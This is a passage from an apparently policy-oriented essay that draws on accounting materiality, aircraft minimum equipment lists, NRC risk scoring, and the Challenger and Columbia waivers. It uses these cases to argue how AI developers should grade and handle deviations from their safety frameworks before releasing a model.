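| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error would get through | Investors |

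In *Assessing Materiality*, the SEC's acting chief accountant, Munter (2022), wrote that the actual error is only the starting point for grading a control deficiency, and that a material weakness can exist without a material error. Suppose one employee can both add suppliers to the system and approve payments to them. Even if the only mistake all year was a $3,000 overpayment, this could be a material weakness, because nothing would have stopped an overpayment of $3 million.

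When a test is run late but finds no problems, this approach works better than a rule that depends on the result. If Heron's testers can skip a round of tests without anyone noticing, the developer has a serious weakness, whatever that round would have found, because the next skipped round may involve a more dangerous model. The middle grade would also be useful, since a near miss would go to the board without a public announcement.

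Grading by what could happen requires more judgement than counting what did happen. A company also has an obvious reason to choose the middle grade, because the top grade means telling investors. Munter asked for particular attention to close calls between those two grades.

### The thresholds auditors actually use

Outsiders seldom see an auditor's materiality threshold. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands require auditors to publish it, but the PCAOB and its international counterpart decided not to require this (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020). Most research has therefore had to infer thresholds from the errors that companies correct.

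Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, used documents that the eight largest audit firms had given to PCAOB inspectors. These contained the actual materiality amounts for 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 clients from 2005 to 2015. Profit, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the amounts. The weight on each varied with circumstances such as how well the client was doing, so auditors were not simply applying 5% of pre-tax profit.

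Auditors who set thresholds near the loose end of the normal range worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, clients more often had to restate their accounts later, which suggests that loose thresholds let real errors through, but only in those cases. Inspectors had picked these audits because they looked risky, so the results may not hold for audits in general. Tests for this problem were mostly reassuring but could not rule it out.

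After the auditor proposes a correction, management can record it or waive it. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper used another large set of inspected audits and found that material misstatements were more common when corrections had been waived. Waivers were also linked to companies' incentives to meet earnings targets, one of the situations the SEC staff had warned about in 1999. Auditors seem to have noticed the risk, because they did more work and charged the client more the following year, after the accounts had been published.

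### Errors corrected quietly

A company that finds a material error in its published accounts must warn investors not to rely on them and reissue them, which is called a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial to the old accounts but needs correcting now, the company can revise the old figures in its next report. This is called a revision, or "little r" restatement, and it attracts much less attention.

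Munter reports that revisions rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, while the total number of restatements fell each year from 2013. Better controls and better audits could explain both trends. NACD, an association of company directors, cites research by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, that supports this explanation. Fraud played a part in only 3% of restatements, and by 2022 the average restatement covered slightly more than a year of accounts. But these figures cover only errors that companies disclosed, so they can't be used to assess errors that companies left uncorrected.

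Munter's staff had seen analyses that appeared biased towards finding an error immaterial. Some companies argued that investors ignored the affected figures, and others that competitors had made the same mistake. The SEC staff had written the 1999 guidance to explain why a small error might matter, but companies also used its qualitative factors to argue that a large error didn't. Munter answered that this argument gets harder to justify as the error grows.

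The most direct evidence on misuse comes from Thompson's *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (2023), which compared revisions with SEC guidance and common benchmarks and judged 29% of them suspect. An earlier version of the study, summarised in her CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), found that 45% of revisions exceeded at least one materiality threshold. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on the method or sample. An outsider also lacks facts that the company had, so some of these revisions may have been justified.

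Thompson also examined motive in her draft. Some companies had clawback rules, which let them recover executives' pay after a restatement but not after a revision. Among companies with material errors by her criteria, 70.1% of those with clawbacks reported the error as a revision, compared with 26.8% of those without. The pattern was stronger where the error met fewer of the criteria, which gave managers more room to argue, and where more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance. Companies that adopt clawbacks may differ from others in ways that explain part of the gap, but honest judgements probably wouldn't follow executives' pay so closely. In October 2022 the SEC adopted rules that extend clawbacks to both kinds of correction, which removes this motive.

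Stock option backdating gave researchers an unusual chance to calculate accounting errors from outside a company. Companies pretended to have granted options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, and so understated executive pay. Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, found that nearly nine in ten companies that appeared to have backdated materially did not restate. Those that did were more likely to face lawsuits and to replace their finance chief. Backdating was deliberate, so companies probably correct honest mistakes more often. The study still suggests that penalties which fall mainly on companies that restate will discourage others from restating. Penalizing AI developers that disclose their deviations could similarly discourage disclosure.

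### Small errors as a warning

An immaterial error can be a sign of other problems even if it did no harm. *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (2021), also by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, found that companies which corrected such errors were more likely to have further errors, weak controls and queries from the SEC later. In the Eller College of Management's summary of the study (2021), Choudhary described immaterial errors as an indicator of trouble as good as or better than material errors.

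This finding supports much more strongly than the nursing-home studies the argument that carelessness over easy requirements predicts failure on hard ones. It is a better reason to keep a full list of small deviations, and to check more closely where the list is long, than to block publication over every small error. A company that finds and corrects its errors may be more honest than one that reports none, and blocking publication would give it a reason to stop looking.

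Audit Analytics' *The Rise of Out of Period Adjustments* gives the example of KBR, an engineering company. In February 2014, KBR disclosed control problems and a $17 million correction, which it treated as immaterial although it was 5.2% of the company's $327 million net income. A later restatement cut that income to $171 million, making the correction almost 10% of it. KBR had judged the error against a profit figure that was itself badly wrong. An AI developer can make the same mistake by calling a skipped test minor because the model's other scores are low, when those scores come from the same weak testing.

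### What a release gate lacks

Auditors can add up errors because they measure them in money. If stock and unpaid bills are each misstated by $180,000, the total is $360,000, which auditors can compare with the limit. Deviations from a safety framework, such as a reassessment that finished nine days late and a filter that blocks 91% of attacks instead of 95%, have no common unit. A developer could convert both into an estimated increase in the chance of serious harm, as in a safety case, but the result would depend mostly on the developer's own assumptions. Auditors also have to estimate some items, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, and they accept wider margins there, but at a release gate nearly every item would be an estimate.

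The second difference is that auditors are accountable for their judgments. Investors can sue them, PCAOB inspectors can examine their files, and they must make sure the audit committee knows about any illegal act that isn't clearly inconsequential, even if the amount is immaterial. The person who calls a deviation minor at an AI company usually works there and faces nothing comparable. Illinois will bring in outside auditors from 2028, but without settled standards it will be hard to show that an auditor was negligent. The evidence on revisions comes from companies that already had independent auditors, so a developer judging its own deviations would probably be even more lenient.

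Accounting researchers can also study thousands of audits and what happened afterwards. For AI, there are only a few public disputes and the four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2024. Developers could start a record by running skipped tests after release and publishing the results, but it would take a long time to become useful. If they ran 20 and found nothing dangerous, the true share of dangerous omissions could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 in a row would be harmless about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 clean results. In the earlier calculation, with a reviewer who misses a fifth of dangerous deviations, strictness becomes the better rule once a dangerous release is about 32 times as harmful as a delay if the share is 14%, or 496 times if it is 1%.

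## Aircraft dispatch and nuclear inspection: tolerance fixed in advance or scored by risk

Auditors judge whether an error is material after they find it, often while the company presses for a particular answer. Airlines and nuclear regulators leave less to judgement at that point. An airline has a list of equipment that is allowed to be out of order when a plane departs, and the authorities approve the list before anything breaks. American nuclear inspectors estimate how much a lapse raised the risk of damage to a reactor's core, and that estimate largely determines how the regulator responds.

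### What may be broken at departure

American aviation rules require strict compliance by default: everything installed on an aircraft must work at the time of flight. The minimum equipment list is an exception. NATA (2024), a trade association for aviation businesses, explains that the manufacturer produces a master list for each aircraft type, which the authorities approve when they certify the type. Each airline then derives its own list to suit its equipment and operating conditions. This list may be stricter than the master list but not more lenient, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve it.

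If the list omits an item that affects airworthiness, the aircraft can't leave unless that item works. The list used by Spanair, a Spanish airline, said that any such item was "automatically required to be operative". Engineers therefore have to study a part before anyone may fly without it. The FAA's *N 8900.625* (2022) covers requests from some operators to fly without items that nobody assessed for this purpose when the aircraft was certified.

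Most entries have a repair deadline, which depends on the item's category. Bentley (2017), writing for an aviation training company, describes the first two categories in the table. The limits in calendar days exclude the day of discovery.

| Category | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry for that item specifies |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

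Many entries also require something to make up for the broken equipment. For example, an airliner in the MD-80 family may fly with a broken parking brake light only if a mechanic carries out a specified task and the takeoff alarm works. That alarm sounds if the pilots start the takeoff with the parking brake set, so it warns of the same danger as the light.

Suppose that on 1 March, the heater that keeps ice off a Spanair aircraft's outside air temperature probe burns out. A pilot writes the defect in the logbook, and a mechanic looks it up. Item 30.8 allows the flight if no icing is known or forecast on the route. The mechanic labels the heater inoperative, records the entry she relied on and releases the aircraft. If icing is forecast for the evening flight, the aircraft can't make that flight. The item is in category C, so the airline has until 11 March to fix the heater.

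Nobody at the gate has to decide how important the heater is. The deadline also stops a temporary tolerance from becoming permanent, as happened with the waivers NASA kept renewing for the Space Shuttle.

### The heater on Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 taxied out at Madrid for a flight to Gran Canaria. The crew noticed that the temperature probe was reading as high as 104°C, though the air was at about 28°C, and they turned back. *Report A-032/2008* (2022), the official investigation by Spain's air accident commission (CIAIAC), describes what happened next.

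The heater was on while the aircraft was on the ground, although it should heat the probe only in flight. A mechanic found item 30.8, and his supervisor also checked it. They expected no icing. The mechanic cut the heater's power by pulling a circuit breaker, put an "inoperative" label on the display and deferred the repair under category C. The aircraft took off about 40 minutes after returning to its stand.

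The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give the wings enough lift at low speed. They had missed several checks that should have revealed this, and the takeoff alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

The heater and the alarm shared a relay, an electrical switch that changes position when the aircraft leaves the ground. In its flight position, the relay turns the heater on and the alarm off. A relay stuck in that position would heat the probe and disable the alarm. Investigators cut the power to the same relay on a similar aircraft in Washington and produced both faults. The probe's high temperature was the only abnormal reading in the cockpit, so if the Spanair aircraft had this fault, the mechanic removed the only visible sign of it when he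 pulled the breaker.

The CIAIAC couldn't establish that a relay fault caused the alarm to fail. In the recovered relay, two contacts in the heater's section had fused together at some point and later separated, which would explain the hot probe. But tests showed that the alarm's section could still work when the heater's section was stuck. Engine data also suggested that the relay had power before takeoff. The alarm may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a broken wire that the fire destroyed.

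Even so, a hot probe was a strong sign of a bad relay. Maintenance records for more than 100 aircraft of the same family contained 26 cases of a probe heating on the ground, and mechanics had fixed 25 of them by replacing the relay. In Boeing's data, the relay was at fault in 72 of 90 cases. The mechanic in Madrid said he hadn't suspected a link between the probe and the alarm. The manufacturer's manual explained how to trace the fault when a heater failed in flight, but not when it came on at the gate.

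The probe had also overheated six times in three days, including the last episode. Crews logged three of these, and mechanics who looked into the earlier reports couldn't reproduce the fault. The night before the accident, a mechanic in Barcelona used the maintenance manual and ran a full test. Spanair's maintenance chief at Madrid told a judicial inquiry that consulting the manual in Madrid would have meant taking the aircraft out of service. With the minimum equipment list, the Madrid mechanic could release it without knowing why the heater was on.

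This is the main weakness of deciding in advance what to tolerate. Item 30.8 made sense for a heater that had stopped heating, because the only danger was ice on the probe, but it made less sense for one that came on at the wrong time, because something else had to be wrong. The CIAIAC argued that the master list entry should have required a test of the takeoff alarm, as the entry for the parking-brake light did.

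Spanair's crews had to test the alarm only before the first flight of the day. The manufacturer had recommended a test before every flight in 1987, after an MD-82 crashed in Detroit, and European regulators made that test compulsory two months after the Madrid accident. A test might still have missed an intermittent fault, but it would have checked the alarm directly, without anyone having to guess why the probe was hot.

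Other sources draw different conclusions from the same events. *Conclusiones Spanair Congreso* (2021), which appears to come from the Spanish parliament's inquiry, stresses that the mechanics stopped the overheating without finding its cause. According to the accident summary *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, the mechanics applied the list incorrectly, but investigators could not link this to the crash. COPAC, the Spanish pilots' professional body, accuses the official investigation of a lack of rigour in its *Revisión Independiente* (2017), especially on how the crew operated the aircraft.

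A strict entry also has no effect unless someone acts on it. In 2007 the crew of another aircraft at Madrid saw indications of a fault in the stall warning system, which had to be working before any flight. The CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2022) found that they took off without trying to identify the cause.

The same mistake could happen at a release gate. Suppose Heron's framework allows a release while the screen that displays customers' usage is blank, as long as staff fix it within three days. The screen goes blank because a server has stopped recording, and the system that detects misuse reads the same records. Staff log a minor defect and release Heron without working misuse detection. Each entry on a list of permitted defects should therefore state which cause it assumes, or require a test of every safeguard that depends on the failed component.

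### From Millstone to four colours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, changed its approach after a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the mid-1990s an engineer there revealed that for years the plant had moved hot fuel into its storage pool sooner than its licence allowed. NRC staff had known and not stopped it. All three reactors shut down, and one never reopened. The NRC then enforced its rules more literally, and companies and their supporters in Congress complained that inspectors were pursuing paperwork with little bearing on safety.

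The agency's method of rating plants made both complaints harder to answer. The NRC writes in its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that people viewed the old ratings as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, each reactor was rated only about once every two years. A poor rating could put a reactor on a Watch List but had few other consequences. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on that list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

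The Reactor Oversight Process replaced this system in April 2000. Every three months, companies now report measures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors look for lapses in how the companies run their plants. For lapses that affect reactor safety, inspectors estimate the added probability of core damage (severe damage to the nuclear fuel). The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets the boundaries in the table below. The table simplifies the agency's responses, because the agency considers a plant's findings and reported measures together.

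| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | The company corrects the lapse under routine inspection |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors return to check that the company has found and fixed the cause |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | A larger inspection looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
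| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A team examines the whole plant, and the NRC considers formal orders |

Inspectors classify lapses too small for Green as minor and give them no colour, but the company must still correct them. The colours determine how much attention a lapse gets from the regulator, not whether the company must correct it. An airline's list does let the airline postpone a correction, but only for a limited time.

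A nuclear plant's licence also contains technical specifications, which set fixed limits on how long important equipment may be out of service before the reactor has to shut down. Whether a reactor may run today depends on these limits rather than on the NRC's colour score, which comes later. An AI developer that copied the colours would therefore still need a rule for what happens to a release while someone works out the score.

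### Scoring a broken pump

Suppose an emergency cooling pump fails a routine test because the maintenance instructions left out a step. Mechanics repair it the same day. The pump passed its previous test 60 days earlier, and nobody knows when it broke. The NRC would treat the incomplete instructions as the lapse and score the danger they caused.

The plant's risk model gives a chance of core damage of 2 in 100,000 a year with the pump working and 14 in 100,000 without it. When analysts don't know the date of a failure, they usually assume that it happened halfway between the two tests, so the pump was out for 30 days. The added risk is

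(14 − 2)/100,000 × 30/365 ≈ 1 in 101,000,

and the finding is White, just below the boundary with Yellow. If records show that the pump broke straight after the earlier test, the added risk doubles to about 1 in 51,000 and the finding is Yellow. If it was out for only three days, the finding is Green, even though the instructions were just as bad.

The risk model matters as much as the dates. If the company persuaded the NRC that its operators could have connected a portable pump in an emergency, which would halve the risk, the 60-day failure would be White again. The company can make such arguments at a public conference or in writing before the decision is final, and it can appeal afterwards.

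This scoring partly avoids rewarding luck. The company gets no credit for the fact that the reactor happened not to need the pump during those 30 days, but it does get credit if the pump happened to break shortly before a test. Under Munter's approach to accounting controls, which is based on how large an error could have got through, the bad instructions would count for more.

A plant can receive different colours for different lapses in the same period. Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania got Green for a faulty valve on a cooling-water pump. It got a preliminary White for a power supply problem that triggered an automatic reactor shutdown, according to TMIA's *Confusing Report Card*, a critical commentary by a local campaign group.

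### Inconsistent and slow

Risk scores made the NRC more consistent about serious lapses than about small ones. The number of Green findings differed considerably between its regions, and the NRC reports that the gap peaked in 2013, the year congressional auditors examined the problem. Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the agency gave it only once, and concerns about which lapses inspectors treated as minor continued to appear in surveys and evaluations up to 2023.

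Inspectors had been making that first decision with screening questions that left a lot to judgement, whereas anything that might be above Green gets a detailed risk analysis and more review. An AI developer that scored its deviations could have the same problem. If a tester wrongly decides that a skipped test is too trivial to score, a better risk model won't help, because it will never be applied to that deviation.

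Careful scoring also takes a long time. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying a lapse that may be above Green, though complex cases can take longer. A review board first agrees on what the lapse was, a panel then assigns a preliminary colour, and the company may respond before the final decision. At that speed, an AI developer might replace a model long before anyone had scored its deviations. The apparent successor to OpenAI's withheld GPT-6.1 Astra followed weeks later.

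When a dispute is about whether a rule applies at all, inspectors may drop it if settling it would take a lot of work and the risk would be very low even if the company was wrong. A release gate could use a similar rule for trivial disputes over wording. That rule wouldn't have ended the argument about the disputed GPT-5.3-Codex safeguard, because nobody could show that the risk was very low.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

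In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of an American football in the steel head that closes the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot.

The NRC had regarded the company that ran Davis-Besse as a good performer. The corrosion had been going on for years, but inspectors hadn't found it, so they had nothing to score. The NRC rated the company's failure Red in 2003, which was probably correct, but by then the danger had passed.

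A separate risk judgement had gone wrong a few months before the discovery. NRC staff knew that plants of this design could develop cracks in the vessel head and wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001. The company argued that a delay would add little risk, and the NRC let it run until 16 February 2002. Government auditors later concluded that the agency's risk estimate was flawed and too low. The estimate covered cracks but not a hole in the head itself, which nobody had considered.

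The warning signs included acid deposits on the vessel head and rust particles that kept clogging the filters of air monitors inside the building, so workers changed the filters far more often than usual. As with Spanair's heater, people dealt with the symptom and kept operating. Neither a list nor a score helps much if nobody asks why a small fault keeps recurring. A developer should therefore investigate a repeated minor deviation, even when its rules would tolerate each occurrence on its own.

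### Fewer inspections from 2025

The NRC has recently cut back the inspections that supply these scores. A 2024 law required the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and a May 2025 presidential order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025, inspectors began checking the minimum number of items under each procedure instead of an average number. In March 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved much larger changes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Together, the changes reduce routine inspection by 38%, which would cut the hours at a typical two-reactor plant from 2,012 a year to about 1,250.

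The case for the cuts is that the plants have become safer. The NRC reports that events which could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns are about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. The average number of findings above Green per year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, although the agency attributes part of that decline to changes in how it scores security lapses. It also acknowledges that it can't calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

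These are reasonable measures, but a good record may be partly due to the inspections that the NRC is now reducing. Davis-Besse also looked like a good plant before the hole was found. The staff's proposed cuts included hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the kind of damage found at Davis-Besse, although they left most of that procedure alone because of its importance to safety.

The agency also moved the line between minor and Green, hoping inspectors would apply it more consistently. At least one staff member formally objected to the plans for screening minor lapses. The new guidance took effect in May 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

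In its January *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC decided that a White finding will no longer count towards its overall response to a plant if the company identified the problem itself, although inspectors will still follow it up. This gives companies less reason to hide mistakes, a problem that also arose with restated accounts. The same rule would suit AI developers, provided an outsider could check that they were reporting in good faith.

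The staff had also proposed ending a separate team inspection of how companies find and correct problems, because it had produced no White findings in ten years. The commissioners kept a smaller version. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a team of two instead of four will now visit every three years and look only at the company's programme for correcting problems.

### Whether AI developers could use either method

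A list works if engineers know how each part can fail and what else depends on it. Airlines have that knowledge because they fly many copies of the same aircraft for decades. The aircraft in the Madrid accident alone had completed 28,133 flights. Even so, the list did not account for a possible connection between a heater and an alarm.

AI developers have comparable knowledge of the routine operations around a model, such as what happens when a monitor is off sick or a server goes down. They know much less about the model itself, including what a skipped test might have revealed, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't. A list for Heron could therefore cover a few operational defects, as in this invented example.

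| What is missing | Release may go ahead if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two named monitors is away | The other monitor can cover the work | 3 days |
| The six-monthly reassessment is late | Nobody has trained Heron further or given it new tools | 14 days |
| The usage screen is blank | Staff have found the cause and tested every safeguard that uses the same records | 3 days |

A missing test of Heron's hacking ability isn't on the list, so it would block the release. The developer could add entries as it learned more, ideally with the approval of someone outside the company, just as an airline can't approve its own list.

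A risk score would be harder to produce. Nuclear engineers can calculate the effect of a broken pump because they have long records of how often pumps fail and a model of how each failure could lead to core damage. No AI developer appears to have published a model of this kind that outsiders trust. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers haven't even defined how much risk they would accept. A colour rating would mean little without that definition.

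The risk estimates would also be too uncertain to sort deviations reliably by colour. White and Yellow each cover a tenfold range of risk. If an estimate for Heron could be ten times too high or too low, a finding in the middle of White might be Green or Yellow, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are probably less certain than that. A developer could still use rough scores to decide which deviations to investigate first, but it shouldn't use them to excuse a deviation, because whoever supplies the estimate could choose almost any colour.

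Repair deadlines would also be harder to enforce on an AI developer than on an airline. An airline that misses one has to ground the aircraft, but it usually has others. A developer that missed one would have to withdraw a model that customers already rely on, and it may be even less willing to do that than to delay the launch. If it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. Tolerance with a repair deadline therefore suits only releases that the developer can reverse, and it requires someone with the power to make the developer reverse them.

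## Space Shuttle waivers before Challenger and Columbia

NASA also had written rules for flying the Space Shuttle with known defects, but unlike an airline's list, they didn't specify in advance which defects were tolerable. Twice, NASA managers kept flying with a problem that seemed more acceptable after each safe return. In January 1986, a seal failed in one of Challenger's booster rockets during launch. In February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

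### How NASA cleared a flight

NASA rated Shuttle components by what their failure could cause. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) lists five ratings.

| Rating | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | Loss of life or the vehicle if the component fails |
| Criticality 1R | Loss of life or the vehicle if the component and its backup both fail |
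| Criticality 2 | Loss of the mission if the component fails |
| Criticality 2R | Loss of the mission if the component and its backup both fail |
| Criticality 3 | Anything less serious |

Most systems had to be fail-safe, meaning the Shuttle could suffer one failure and still end its mission successfully. NASA rated any component that broke this rule Criticality 1 and could fly it only under a waiver.

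A launch constraint prohibited future flights because of a serious unsolved problem. It applied until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the next flight.

Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review in stages. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers then reported to the Shuttle programme manager in Houston, and about two weeks before launch the head of space flight in Washington chaired the final review. Officials at each level relied heavily on what those below them chose to report.

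### How the limit on seal damage grew

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, two rubber O-rings sealed in the hot gas, with the second ring as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings.

A 1977 test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, which loosened the rings. NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable. NASA still rated the field joint 1R in 1980, although, according to the same entry, nobody could verify that the backup ring would seal once pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

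After further tests, NASA changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982. It approved a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next flight. Two officials said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed the waiver denied this. Managers continued to believe the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and problem reports still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

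The Rogers Commission traced the damage that engineers found on boosters recovered after flights.

| Flight | Damage | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Nobody raised it at the next readiness review |
| February 1984 | Gas burned a field-joint ring and a nozzle-joint ring | Analysis put the worst possible burn at 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test |
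| January 1985 | Gas passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a backup ring | The final review cited the short exposure and the backup ring |
| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the backup lost 0.032 inches | Managers blamed a weak leak test and raised its pressure |

NASA originally expected no damage to the booster O-rings. By 1984 it accepted damage up to the amount a ring had survived in a laboratory, which was about 5% more than the predicted worst case. When a member of the commission that investigated Challenger suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, that NASA's criteria had loosened as the damage grew, he agreed.

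The April 1985 damage was more than twice the predicted maximum for the first ring and eight times the maximum for the backup. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the damage hadn't also cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start. Putty in front of it had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak test, but the field joints were already getting a stronger test.

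That was a reasonable argument, but the stronger test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Nozzle rings were damaged on 12% of flights when NASA tested at the original pressure, 56% after it doubled the pressure, and 88% after a second doubling. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but accepted them because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

### A constraint waived six times

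In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters because of the nozzle damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to check before each flight whether the latest damage was still within the range that earlier flights and tests had shown to be acceptable.

This waiver expired after every flight, but the person who renewed it was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch. An expiry date alone is therefore weak protection. A developer that let its release manager renew a waiver for each new model would have the same problem.

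NASA's rules required Mulloy's office to tell the programme manager in Houston about the constraint, but it didn't. The Rogers Commission found that neither the programme manager nor the head of space flight knew of the constraint or its waivers, although Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the seals. NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider constraints and waivers.

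In December 1985 Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his company's project director asking for the seal problem to be closed, although he and his colleagues were still working on a repair. Four days later the director asked Marshall to close it. When the Commission asked Russell why he had wanted it closed, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger launched five days later, with no waiver on record for that flight.

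### What a safe return proves

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette because NASA took each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight. Safe returns are some evidence of safety, but even if all 24 earlier flights had been identical trials, their safe returns would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% (0.88^24 ≈ 0.05).

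The flights differed in temperature, and cold rubber springs back into shape more slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. In a real joint, the O-rings had a fraction of a second to seal.

The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. The Commission's records allow a fuller comparison, which also separates flights by leak-test pressure.

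| Leak test on field joints | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| First nine flights, mostly at 50 or 100 psi | No flights this cold | 1 of 8 (one pair of boosters was lost at sea) |
| Next fifteen flights, at 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

All the cold flights had the stronger leak test, so the test could explain some of their damage. But among the fifteen flights that had the test, all four cold ones were damaged, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones would be 1 in 91. The Commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm flights after seeing the results, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but the rubber tests are separate evidence that temperature mattered.

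Four safe flights in the cold are compatible with a failure rate of about 50%. The joints on those flights were never colder than 53°F, and Challenger's were at about 31°F.

Suppose Heron's developer skipped the same hacking test for three previous models and no harm followed. If those models were less capable, their record is weak evidence about whether Heron can break into a power company, just as Shuttle launches in warm weather were weak evidence about whether the O-rings would seal in the cold.

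### Deviance within the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation gradually come to treat as normal something they once regarded as a warning. Each decision seems reasonable in light of the previous one, so nobody notices how far they have moved from the original standard.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct, so she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations in detail. She concluded that these actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Waivers, for example, were part of a formal procedure.

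According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission blamed managers more directly, concluding that they knew or should have known the joints were dangerous and had failed to tell senior officials. Mulloy's office also clearly broke the rules by not reporting the launch constraint. If it had reported the constraint, someone in Houston or Washington might have stopped the flights.

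But many of the failures were in the rules themselves. In 1983 NASA dropped a requirement that project offices report safety problems and trends to the programme manager. On the morning of Challenger's launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right booster and didn't report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperature. NASA had qualified the boosters for 40°F to 90°F, but Mulloy pointed out that the propellant's average temperature was within specifications. By his reading, there was no deviation, even though the joints were near freezing.

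A gate that enforced the launch rules as written might therefore have let Challenger fly. But strictly enforcing the fail-safe rule would have stopped flights in December 1982, when NASA admitted that the field joint lacked a reliable backup. It would also have stopped them over every other component that needed a waiver.

### Foam as a maintenance problem

The Shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam. A basic requirement was that no debris should strike the Shuttle, but foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with clear enough images to check, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now. NASA lacked such images for 30% of all missions. The left bipod ramp, a large piece of foam near the front of the tank, had lost foam on at least seven missions, and NASA hadn't known about some of these losses.

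When foam hit the heat-resistant tiles on the Shuttle's underside, technicians repaired the damage before the next flight. Managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. But the original specification for the leading edges of the wings required essentially no resistance to impacts.

In October 2002 bipod foam came off again. NASA accepted the risk at the readiness review for the next mission, which returned safely, so Columbia's managers had a recent argument for continuing to fly. They could not have called foam dangerous without contradicting a review in which many of them had taken part.

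Foam struck Columbia's left wing on its next launch, in January 2003. A tile expert predicted a gouge like those on earlier flights and advised managers to treat any tile damage as something to repair after landing. Engineers asked for outside help in photographing the wing in orbit. The mission manager asked several colleagues, but not the engineers studying the strike, whether anyone had a formal "requirement" for the pictures. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

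NASA distinguished events within its previous experience, called "in-family", from those outside it, so a defect could become in-family simply by recurring. In 1986, the Rogers Commission had criticised a similar practice of tracking only problems outside past experience, because the seal damage had stopped getting attention as a result. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers were still relying on past success instead of testing. According to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), the Board studied the normalization of deviance in both accidents.

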